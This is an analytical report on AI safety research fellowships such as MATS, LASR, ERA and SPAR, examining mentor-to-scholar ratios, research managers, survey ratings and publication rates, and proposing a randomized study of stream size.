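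Counting papers would be a poor way to compare ERA with LASR. ERA scholars present at a symposium and submit written work in a form that suits the project, which could be a policy brief, a technical report or a strategy for a new organization. A brief that changes a regulator's mind may achieve more than a workshop paper, but a count of papers would leave it out. Comparing the share of scholars who finish the output they planned would be fairer, though it would favor those who planned something easy.

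### Four scholars on one project or on four

A mentor with four scholars can put them all on one project, as LASR does, or give each scholar a separate project, which is what most ERA scholars have. The ratio is four scholars per mentor either way. The hours in the table below are assumptions, since LASR doesn't publish its supervisors' hours and ERA specifies only the length of the mentor call. Each week, the mentor is assumed to spend an hour meeting about each project, half an hour keeping up with its subject, and 15 minutes checking each scholar's work.

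| Mentor's weekly time | One joint project | Two pairs | Four separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Keeping up with the subject | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h |
| Checking each scholar's work | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total | 2 h 30 min | 4 h | 7 h |

The joint project takes about a third of the time, though checking the work takes just as long because four people run the same number of experiments either way. With only two and a half hours a week, a mentor of four separate projects would have about 22 minutes for each project's meeting and subject combined. But scholars with their own projects get the mentor's full attention for an hour, while those on a team share it.

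Joint work also takes coordination time that the table leaves out, because someone has to divide the tasks and settle disagreements about direction. Adding an hour a week for this would bring the joint total to 3 hours 30 minutes, still half the time needed for four projects. Program staff can do some of the coordination.

The saving also depends on the team working on a single project. In 2023, a LASR team studied a method for detecting whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. It wrote a paper explaining how the method works and a blog post on attacks that corrupt a model's answers. Those topics are close enough for one supervisor to follow easily, but a team working on four unrelated questions would need nearly as much supervision time as four separate projects.

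Some research divides well among four people. Another 2023 team compared 17 ways of specifying a task for an AI system, and each member could plausibly have taken several. A project that depends on one long training run would suit a team of four less well, because three people might spend much of the week waiting for the fourth.

Joint projects also let a program be more selective about proposals. In Summer 2024, LASR's five teams could use the best five of about 12 proposals. If each of the 20 scholars had needed a separate project, LASR would have had to use all 12, find about eight more, and recruit supervisors with enough time for them.

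But a bad choice then affects the whole team. Suppose each project has a 30% chance of producing no paper. Whether four scholars share one project or work on four separate ones, an average of 2.8 end up with a paper. The chance that all four end up without one is 30% with a joint project, but less than 1% with separate projects that fail independently. Projects under one mentor won't be fully independent, since a mentor who becomes too busy could cause all of them to fail. A joint project may also be less likely to fail, because four full-time people can put in about 1,900 hours over 12 weeks, while one person can put in 480. LASR similarly tells applicants that a full-time team can be more rigorous.

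Scholars on a joint project can get quick help from people who know the same code and data. One Summer 2024 scholar wrote that working in a team made their research faster, and LASR recommends the program to people who like being accountable to a group. Scholars may therefore get more peer help on a team, although LASR hasn't measured this. But teammates may share a mistaken assumption that someone on a different project would question. ERA's scholars share an office where they can discuss one another's work, and some start group projects on the side.

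Differences in effort can also be harder to see in a team. A supervisor who sees the group once a week may not notice that two people are doing most of the work, which would be clear if each scholar had their own project. This is a problem for those two scholars, and it makes the supervisor's references less reliable. ERA admits scholars individually, then lets them ask to work in a team and tries to find them partners with similar interests. Those teams should have fewer reluctant members, but ERA can't be sure that enough people with compatible interests will ask.

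Separate projects have the clearest advantage in first authorship. Four scholars who each write a paper can all be first authors, while a team of four has one first position to give or share. LASR's Winter 2027 call doesn't include a rule for author order. The team could list everyone as contributing equally, which is fair if it's true, but a PhD admissions committee or an employer would learn little about what each person did. A short statement of who designed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text would help, especially if the team agreed on the roles before it knew how good the results would be.

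## Research managers and the shortage of mentor time

Putting several scholars on one project saves a mentor time, but it limits what each scholar can study. A program can also hire staff to do the parts of supervision that don't need the mentor's expertise. MATS has published the most detailed evidence on how well that works.

### Signs that a mentor is stretched

Scholars in Winter 2023–24 reported a median of 2.0 hours of mentor contact a week (mean 3.0), but some had less. In a comment that MATS published, one remote scholar wrote that in the last two or three weeks, they met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and mostly gave updates. The mentor gave almost no help with the project on Slack, so the scholar relied on other people. Another scholar, who rated mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, had a mentor who read their updates every day and sent new ideas several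 times a week.

Calls full of updates are a warning sign because the mentor's expertise adds little to that part of the meeting. If a scholar spends 20 minutes of a half-hour call explaining what happened since last week, only 10 minutes are left for advice. A good written update beforehand could free most of those 20 minutes and take the mentor little time to read.

About half of the Summer 2023 scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level side of the project, while the other half had mentors who were more involved in the implementation. MATS found no correlation between a mentor's involvement in details and the time they spent communicating with scholars, so a mentor who stays out of the details isn't necessarily short of time. More mentor time also wouldn't fix every complaint. One Winter 2023–24 scholar realized too late that their mentor wanted to concentrate on coding and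 not discuss the larger questions.

### Why scholars don't ask for more time

In Summer 2023, 55% of the scholars MATS surveyed thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more support time if asked. Some of these mentors might have agreed, but scholars who expect a refusal may not ask.

Scholars also have a reason to hide problems from their mentors, who evaluate them. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 scholars who applied for the extension phase after Winter 2023–24, based partly on their mentors' endorsements. Grantmakers may also ask for a mentor's opinion. A scholar who has been stuck for two weeks may therefore not mention the problem until it is solved, even though the mentor's advice would help most while the scholar is stuck.

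MATS initially dealt with this by keeping its coaches separate from anyone who evaluated scholars. A reader of its Summer 2023 retrospective suggested also telling mentors how common certain problems were, without identifying anyone. That could work for a whole cohort, but a mentor with two scholars would easily guess who was struggling.

### From optional coaching to research management

The Summer 2023 coaching service, Scholar Support, had five coaches who helped with planning, productivity, careers and communication. Scholars booked meetings when they wanted them. Of the 60 scholars, 49 had at least one meeting, but ten used half of the 160 hours.

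Coaches didn't usually meet mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both were waiting weeks for feedback, perhaps nobody would notice the pattern. MATS also came to think that its strict confidentiality policy was wasting useful information. Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and coaches could help more if they understood the mentors' goals, which often changed during the program.

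In the autumn 2023 extension phase, a MATS staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar mentored by Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the scholar needed more computing power, and whether they had feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a weekly report. Perez said the reports were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner.

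One mentor's enthusiasm is weak evidence, but MATS made research management its main form of support that winter, and 92% of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey had met a research manager at least once.

In *About my Job*, a senior research manager in London describes helping scholars set weekly goals, prepare for mentor meetings, improve drafts and apply for jobs or funding. The manager also summarized progress for mentors and helped them plan milestones.

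Research managers can also connect scholars with people who have worked on similar problems. During the spring 2024 extension, some scholars were building on the research of a former scholar they did not know. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. It thought such introductions were feasible when one manager had worked with both groups, but difficult across entire cohorts.

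The weekly reports weaken the separation between support and evaluation. MATS planned to give mentors summaries only with scholars' consent, and the London manager removed anything sensitive from meeting notes. But one mentor valued hearing from the research manager about anything the scholar "doesn't say directly to me". This helps the mentor but could make a scholar less willing to talk to the manager. It would help if managers explained at the first meeting what they will pass on and let scholars read each report before the mentor does. MATS also has a separate community manager for conflicts and emotional support.

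### What scholars and mentors gained

After Winter 2023–24, MATS asked scholars and mentors what research management had been worth to them:

| Estimated benefit over ten weeks | Scholars: median | Scholars: mean | Mentors: median | Mentors: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Equivalent cash grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

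These figures are people's guesses about what would have happened without a research manager, and MATS had no comparison group. The mentor sample was also small. The mentors' grant values totaled $88,000 with a mean of $5,900, which suggests that only about 15 mentors answered.

The scholars' medians, ten extra hours and a 10% increase in work, are also hard to reconcile. Ten hours is 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week, so most of the increase would have to come from using time better. A manager could easily have that effect by persuading a scholar to drop a hopeless experiment. But people might also choose a round number like 10% when they aren't sure.

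The old coaching service did about as well for scholars who used it. In Summer 2023, the median scholar who had coaching reported gaining eight productive hours over eight weeks, also one hour a week. Scholars' average likelihood of recommending each service was 7.9 out of 10. But the summer scholars had chosen to book coaching, while research management reached nearly everyone, so the similar results suggest that the new service helped more people.

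The improvement was clearer for mentors, who had little contact with the coaches. One mentor who was short of time said the research manager helped their scholar write reports, which let the mentor concentrate on the content. The manager also noticed small problems that the mentor could then address at the next meeting. Otherwise, the mentor would probably have learned of them much later or not at all.

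One experienced scholar who worked alone didn't think meetings with a research manager were a great use of time, apart from some help with the Research Plan. 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. The London manager, whose background was in financial technology, found that deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary because questions about priorities and uncertainties could help with almost any project. But those questions won't help much when a scholar needs to know whether a surprising result is real or caused by a bug.

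### Whether mentors could take more scholars

MATS argued that research managers reduce the time each scholar needs from a mentor. Funding was a tighter limit than time for most mentors in Winter 2023–24, but MATS expected research management to let mentors take more scholars in a better-funded cohort.

The reported savings were too small to make much difference for most mentors. The median scholar had about 20 hours of contact with their mentor over the ten weeks, while the median mentor gained four productive hours, about a fifth of the time needed to mentor another scholar. The mean gain was 8.9 hours, about 30% of the mean contact time of 30 hours.

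Altogether, the mentors gained about 130 hours, enough for six more scholars at 20 hours each. But those hours were spread across about 15 mentors, and the median mentor gained only about a fifth of the time one scholar needs. The mean gain was more than twice the median, so a few mentors probably saved much more time than the rest, and those few might have been able to take another scholar.

Four hours would cover more of the time an extra scholar needs in a stream where scholars share meetings. If one of the two weekly hours is a group meeting, an extra scholar needs only ten more hours from the mentor, and four hours is two-fifths of that. But a new scholar also brings drafts, and reading them may not count as communication. MATS also asked about productive hours in general, so some mentors may have gained time for their own research without spending less time on mentoring.

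A research manager saves a mentor time only by doing work the mentor would otherwise have done. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the same support themselves, but 57% would probably not have spent the time. Research management mainly gave their scholars help they would otherwise have gone without. The other 43% probably or almost certainly would have spent the time, so only these mentors could have gained hours for someone else.

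Sometimes a research manager makes more work for a mentor. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after the manager passed on scholars' feedback. If that mentor had four scholars, replacing an hour-long group meeting with four half-hour meetings would have added an hour a week. The scholars may well have been better off, but the mentor would have had less time to take on a fifth.

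Research managers might do more to help a program recruit mentors who have very little time than to help each mentor take more scholars. They also help ERA recruit such mentors. The recruitment explanation fits MATS's later growth better, since MATS added mentors much faster than scholars. MATS was still limiting places, so the fall in scholars per mentor doesn't disprove its claim, but it isn't evidence that mentors were using the saved time to take more scholars.

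The extension phase suggests that research managers can partly make up for an absent mentor. In spring 2024, scholars found research management more helpful than during the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and scholars had to be more independent. Even so, former scholars advised future ones to have a plan in case their mentor was absent. Some junior scholars also didn't know what to ask a research manager for, so managers may need to offer specific help instead of waiting for requests.

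### How many scholars each research manager has

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, said a research manager usually supports "something like 6 scholars". MATS's advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) gives a much wider range, with a team of three or four managers supporting roughly 20 to 64 scholars, depending on what the scholars and mentors need.

In autumn 2026, MATS's staff page listed 28 people as research managers or senior research managers. Each cohort has more than 100 scholars (MATS, *Program Talent Manager*, 2026), and recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 (MATS, *Extension Program Manager*, 2026). Because extensions last at least six months, the managers may support both groups at once.

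Other organizations have advertised similar jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) listed *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Two listings from spring 2026 are for part-time work: *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, which is remote or in Cambridge and probably at ERA, and *Research Manager, AI Governance*, which is mostly in London.

| Research managers | Scholars each | Basis |
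|---|---|---|
| MATS extension in London, spring 2024 | about 8 | 2 full-time staff for about 16 scholars |
| MATS, typical load | about 6 | Filan's estimate |
| MATS, March 2026 | 5 to 21 | 20 to 64 scholars for 3 or 4 managers |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | about 6 | 28 managers for at least 170 scholars |
| GovAI | 10 to 15 | job advertisement |
| Part-time, Cambridge or remote | 5 to 8 projects | job advertisement |
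| Part-time, mostly London | 8 to 14 | job advertisement |

The spring 2024 figure would be higher if the two London staff also looked after remote scholars. The March 2026 figures would be lower if senior managers took on some scholars themselves, which the advertisement allows.

At ERA, a research manager may also become a scholar's mentor, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Research Managers*. A program that allows this should say whether it counts these managers as mentors, staff or both.

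In *About my Job*, the London manager estimated that each scholar takes about 30 minutes of meetings and 60 minutes of follow-up work a week, based mostly on the extension phase. At that rate, six scholars would take nine hours a week and 15 would take 22.5. Managers also have to work with mentors and run internal projects, but on these numbers many could take more than six scholars.

The follow-up work comes in bursts. In 2024, the NeurIPS submission deadline fell during the extension phase. If every scholar needed four hours of help with a paper that week, a manager with six scholars would spend 24 hours on papers, and a manager with 15 would spend 60. A load that is manageable on average can therefore become impossible when scholars most need help.

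### What research managers cost

MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. For ten weeks, that is about $25,000 to $35,000, or $4,200 to $5,800 per scholar if the manager supports six. Benefits and office costs would add to this.

In Winter 2023–24, scholars and mentors together valued research management at about $184,000, or $3,300 for each of the 56 scholars who completed the survey. By that measure, a manager on 2026 pay would need to support roughly eight to 11 scholars to be worth the cost. But this estimate covers only the value to the people who received the service, and a donor who cares about the research might value it more.

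Filan made a more favorable comparison. He reported that scholars estimated, on average, that research management helped them get 18% more done. If the estimates are right, which Filan called plausible but not obvious, six scholars with research management produce about one extra scholar's worth of work. At the 14% average from Winter 2023–24, it would take seven scholars.

Adding a scholar for ten weeks would cost about $15,000 in stipend at the current rate, plus living and travel costs. That may well be cheaper than a research manager, but the scholar would also need about 20 hours of a mentor's time. Hiring a manager therefore makes more sense when mentor time is scarcer than money. The comparison also covers only the work done during the program. MATS exists mainly to produce researchers, and a manager who helps six scholars get more done doesn't add a seventh researcher to the field,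 though the help may make the six better at their jobs.

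## What the reports show about results at different ratios

None of the five fellowships appears to have published scholars' results by stream size. SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA and Anthropic report outcomes for whole cohorts or for everyone who has taken part, so outsiders can't tell whether scholars who had a mentor to themselves did better than those in groups of six. MATS has published much more than the others, but it also averages over everyone in a cohort.

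The best remaining evidence comes from comparing MATS cohorts, because MATS's headcount ratio fell from 4.0 in Summer 2023 to 1.7 in Summer 2025. If the lower ratio helped scholars a lot, their results might have improved over the same period. The published figures show no clear improvement, but they are too rough to rule out an effect large enough to matter to a program.

### Ratings from two cohorts

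MATS surveyed scholars and mentors in both Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24, when the headcount ratio fell from 4.0 to about 3.

| Average rating out of 10 | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' rating of their mentor or mentorship | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Mentors' support for the scholar continuing | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The rating of mentors should respond most directly to how much time mentors have, and it rose by only 0.1. But these surveys could easily miss a real improvement. If 60 scholars answered each time and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be about half a point. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.6.

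Scholars can also rate a mentor highly without getting much from them. In Summer 2023, 61% of scholars told MATS that at least half the program's value came from their mentor. Many of those who credited their mentor with less still rated them highly. One scholar attributed 20% of the value to their mentor, who made introductions and reviewed the team's paper but mostly listened. A scholar in a crowded stream might therefore be just as satisfied with their mentor but learn less.

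MATS also found that, after controlling for the mentor's rating, scholars who started the program that summer worried about their publication record but no longer were by the end tended to give their mentors more credit. MATS took this as a sign that mentors were especially valuable to scholars who published. It could also mean that people who have just published feel generous towards their mentors.

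The two scores of 8.1 for mentors' support come from different questions. In the summer, mentors rated how strongly they supported the scholar's research continuing. In the winter, MATS asked how strongly they believed the scholar should get further support from MATS or grantmakers. A mentor could like a project and still think the money should go to someone else. MATS also warned that, for the summer ratings, mentors had different standards and some hadn't answered.

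The likelihood of recommending MATS rose the most, but that rating covers the whole program. By the winter, the main program had gone from eight weeks to ten and moved to a different campus in Berkeley, research management had replaced optional coaching, and most of the mentors were new. The two extra weeks of research might have raised the ratings even if every stream had stayed the same size.

### What former scholars valued in mentors

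In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

The mentors who provided less value generally lacked time or mentoring experience, while those who provided the most value had more of both. Several of the most valuable mentors did safety research at companies that build the largest AI models. Those jobs were presumably demanding, so mentors can have enough time even with such a job.

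This finding comes closer to the question than anything else MATS has published, but it is about mentors' time and experience, not the number of scholars. A mentor with half an hour a week for one scholar is short of time, and so is a mentor with six hours for twelve, but a smaller stream would help only in the second case. MATS didn't publish the sizes of the streams involved or the number of mentors in each group. It also didn't separate lack of time from lack of experience, although an inexperienced mentor might need training more than a smaller stream.

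The survey is less useful for comparing publication rates. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the LessWrong forum. That is about 49 of the roughly 157 alumni. If none of the alumni who didn't respond had published, the true rate would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but successful alumni may have been more willing to answer.

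### Publications after the spring 2024 extension

After Winter 2023–24, 36 of the 63 scholars continued for four more months. Most told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. Whether a scholar produces a paper therefore depends heavily on getting an extension, as well as on what happened in the original stream.

About 75% of the extension scholars published their results as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. According to the summary of the MATS report, conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published anything, or about 43% of extension scholars, but according to the body, 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. MATS collected its data through interviews and two surveys with 16 and 18 responses, so the percentages may describe only about half of the scholars.

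Even exact figures would be weak evidence about the ratio's effect. MATS had already selected these scholars as promising, and mentors were less involved in the extension, which makes it harder to credit the results to the winter mentoring.

Looking only at extension scholars could also hide harm from large streams. Suppose half the scholars in large streams fall behind and don't get an extension, while everyone in small streams gets one. The remaining scholars from large streams might publish as often as those from small ones, so a fair comparison has to include everyone who started.

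### Publication counts from an unsigned analysis

More recent figures come from the analysis of MATS admissions cited earlier, which is dated May 10, 2026 and lists no author or organization. It combines applications, mentors' evaluations, publications and alumni surveys. The analysis uses detailed internal records, so the data probably came from MATS, but MATS may not have checked or endorsed the conclusions. The technical notes mention software bugs and information "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did much of the work.

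Some of the written conclusions also conflict with the tables. According to the commentary on a 2025 alumni survey, alumni named improved skills less often than connections or a stronger resume when asked how MATS had helped them. But in the table above it, skills have the most mentions (32), followed by resumes (30) and connections (24). The counts are safer to use than the commentary.

There are 31 analyses in total. The summary contains no result by stream size, and none of the eight comparisons across cohorts listed in *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* is about stream size either. But another of the pages, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, has counts of people who published, which can be set beside the headcount ratios:

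| Cohort | Headcount ratio | People counted | With a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 3.2 (or 2.7) | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | about 2.3 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2.0 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 1.7 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Each row combines the main program and extension groups, which the analysis lists separately. The analysis counts each person once, under the latest phase they took part in, so the main program figures exclude anyone who went on to an extension. For Winter 2023–24, 54% of the 26 people listed under the main program had published, compared with 76% of the 25 listed under the extension. Using 54% as the rate for the whole cohort would leave out most of the scholars who published. People who returned for a later cohort are counted in that cohort instead, which may explain why only 51 of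 the 63 scholars from that winter appear.

According to the analysis, the Winter 2025–26 scholars had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the Summer 2024 scholars, so the drop to 14% doesn't mean that the winter scholars did badly. Even six months seems too high an estimate if the main program ran from January to March, as it did two years earlier.

These rates can rise quickly. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, about 12 of the 33 respondents from the Summer 2025 cohort (36%) reported a publication. By May 2026, 57 of 96 (59%) had one. More successful alumni were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the rate for the whole cohort may have risen by more than 23 percentage points.

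In the first three rows, the share with a publication rose from 65% to 77% as the ratio fell, even though the later scholars had had less time to publish. This is consistent with a lower ratio helping, but the rise between the first two cohorts was 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16, and the 12 missing scholars from Winter 2023–24 could change that cohort's rate considerably. The share of people listed under an extension also rose, from 49% in Winter 2023–24 to 63% in Winter 2024–25, and those people published more often in every cohort. More or longer extensions could therefore have raised the publication rate even if the ratio had no effect.

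MATS's later figures don't break results down at all. In its call for Summer 2026, MATS reported more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations from 446 scholars over four years. That is about one paper for every three scholars, but a paper can have several scholars as authors, and the total combines cohorts with very different ratios.

### Mentors' evaluations and research plans

Mentors rate scholars during the program, so their evaluations don't have the same problem with time. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, reports average evaluations of 7.20 out of 10 in Summer 2024, 7.34 in Winter 2024–25, 7.16 in Summer 2025 and 7.52 in Winter 2025–26. The average barely changed from Summer 2024 to Summer 2025, while the headcount ratio fell by about a quarter.

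Each evaluation averages four scores, for skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The scores mostly rise and fall together. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 60–80% of the variation and attributes this to a halo effect, where a mentor who is impressed by a scholar tends to score them highly on everything.

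These overall impressions may depend on stream size even if the quality of the scholars' work doesn't. A mentor with six scholars knows each of them less well and may rank them against one another, while a mentor with one scholar has to compare that scholar with people outside the stream or with their own expectations. So a steady average could mean that the scholars were equally good in each cohort, or just that mentors tend to give scores of around seven.

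Reviewers other than the mentor grade research plans, which should make the grades fairer across streams, but the grades hardly correlate with the other measures. The unsigned analysis *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The correlation between research plan grades and mentors' evaluations was 0.23 in Winter 2024–25, 0.11 in Summer 2025 and 0.06 in Winter 2025–26. The correlation between the grades and whether a scholar later published was between −0.03 and 0.08.

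Part of the reason may be that all these scholars had already passed a demanding selection process, which makes it harder to predict who will do best. MATS also found in Summer 2023 that some scholars put little effort into the research plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and that some mentors told scholars to concentrate on their research instead. If small streams produced better research plans, that wouldn't show that they also produced more papers.

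### How large streams can look better than they are

Programs such as MATS tend to give more scholars to the mentors they rate highly, so larger streams probably have better mentors. If a program one day releases results by stream size, scholars in large streams might therefore publish more often even if large streams do some harm.

An invented program shows how misleading this could be. It has five strong mentors and ten average ones. A strong mentor's only scholar would have an 80% chance of publishing, and an average mentor's would have a 50% chance. Each additional scholar in the stream lowers everyone's chance by five percentage points. The program gives four scholars to each strong mentor and one to each average mentor:

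| Streams | Scholars | Chance of publishing | Expected to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 streams of four, strong mentors | 20 | 65% | 13 |
| 10 streams of one, average mentors | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Being in a stream of four instead of a stream of one lowers a scholar's result by 15 points, since the strong mentors who lead the large streams would have got a scholar of their own to 80%. In a simple comparison, scholars in the large streams still do 15 points better, because the difference between the mentors is worth 30 points.

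A program can be right to give its best mentors large streams even though every scholar in them would do better in a smaller stream with the same mentor. If the program in this example gave all 15 mentors two scholars each, scholars with strong mentors would have a 75% chance of publishing and those with average mentors a 45% chance. The expected number of scholars who publish would then be 16.5 instead of 18.

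Some excellent mentors insist on taking only one scholar, and if there are enough of them, the bias will instead make small streams look better than they are. At MATS, the rule for allocating slots makes a bias towards large streams more likely, but nobody has published the figures needed to measure it.

### Differences between scholars

Well-known mentors often have more applicants to choose from, so their scholars may have been more likely to publish wherever they went. The unsigned analysis, which used applications to predict who would later publish, supports this to some extent. Given one scholar who published and one who didn't, its model gave the higher score to the one who published 72–78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% by chance. The true figures are probably lower, because the model was tested on the same scholars it was fitted to. For the two most recent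 cohorts, the most useful predictor was a score for the applicant's publication record.

Comparing scholars whose applications looked equally strong would only partly correct for this, because applications leave out much of what matters. In the three cohorts from Winter 2024–25 to Winter 2025–26, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, each time in a sample of fewer than 60 scholars. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got into MATS but were almost unrelated to mentors' evaluations of the scholars who were admitted.

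Mentors often have more than application scores to go on when they choose scholars. They may have interviewed a scholar, set a work test or watched them finish a small project, so two scholars with identical scores can differ in ways that mentors noticed but that aren't recorded in the data. Correcting for application scores would remove some of a popular mentor's advantage, but probably not most of it.

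Comparing whole cohorts avoids the problem of who gets which mentor, but the applicant pool and the selection process also changed between cohorts. The number of applicants grew from 878 for Winter 2024–25 to about 2,200 for Summer 2026, according to the unsigned analysis. Each stream reviewed its own applicants up to Summer 2025, some of the review was central the following winter, and MATS centralized the application review for Summer 2026. That summer also had the lowest announced headcount ratio so far. If its scholars do unusually well, the ratio, the larger applicant pool and the new selection process will all be possible explanations.

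### A comparison that would answer the question

The best way to find out whether stream size matters is to compare the same mentors at different stream sizes. In the invented program, comparing a strong mentor's scholars in streams of one and four would show the true loss of 15 points.

But past records can mislead even here, because programs may give mentors more scholars after good results. Suppose a mentor takes two scholars, each with a 60% chance of doing well whatever the size of the stream. There is a 36% chance that both do well. If they do, and the program then gives the mentor four scholars, on average 60% of those will do well. The larger stream will seem to have lowered the success rate from 100% to 60%, when in fact the first two scholars were lucky. MATS used ratings from scholars and research managers to set returning mentors' slots for Winter 2024–25, so its records could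 contain this kind of false decline.

Drawing lots would solve the problem. MATS's joint mentor applications for Winter and Summer 2027 would make this fairly easy to arrange:

1. Find mentors who would be comfortable with either two or four scholars.
2. Draw lots to decide which mentors get four in the winter and two in the summer, and which get two in the winter and four in the summer. Each mentor takes six scholars over the year either way, so the program needs no extra places.
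3. Have mentors rank their applicants before they learn how many they can take, then compare the top two scholars from each stream.
4. Record each scholar's individual and group hours with the mentor, and whether they got an extension.
5. Measure everyone's results 18 months after the main program ends, including those who left early or didn't get an extension.

The ranking matters because a mentor who takes four scholars instead of two has to accept lower-ranked applicants. If the third and fourth choices are weaker, the average result will fall even if sharing the mentor harms no one. Comparing only each mentor's top two choices separates the effect of sharing a mentor from the effect of admitting lower-ranked scholars. The program should still record how the third and fourth scholars do, since their work is the main reason to have a larger stream.

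The 18-month interval would give every cohort the same amount of time and leave time for even a 12-month extension to finish. But by the time the results for a winter cohort arrived, the program would have chosen the mentors and scholars for several later cohorts. Measuring at six months as well would give an early indication, though many papers wouldn't be out yet.

Extensions complicate the summer half of the study, because a mentor who took four scholars in the winter may still be supervising three of them. A summer stream of two could then be almost as crowded as a stream of four. The winter half doesn't have this problem if the mentors start with similar numbers of extension scholars, so the program should report the winter results separately.

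A study that measured only publications would also have to be very large. Taking the top two scholars from each stream, 30 mentors would provide 60 scholars at each stream size. If 60% of those in small streams published, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the rate in large streams fell to about 35%. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 380 scholars at each size, so the same study would have to run for more than six years. Comparing each mentor's small stream with the same mentor's large stream might reduce these numbers somewhat.

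Outside reviewers who don't know the stream size could give an answer sooner by scoring each scholar's best piece of work out of ten. If their scores varied about as much as mentors' evaluations have at MATS, 60 scholars at each stream size would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.6 points. A difference in contact hours would probably be detectable with even fewer scholars, although more contact doesn't always lead to better research. The study should also track the mentors' own research, because a larger stream could keep a mentor from finishing a paper even if it doesn't harm the scholars.

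SPAR's list of Spring 2025 projects already allows a rougher comparison. Anyone could search for papers from those projects and compare how often the 22 projects with one to three scholars and the 21 with more scholars produced one. The same biases would apply because mentors chose their own group sizes, and with so few projects, only a difference of about 40 percentage points would stand out clearly from chance.
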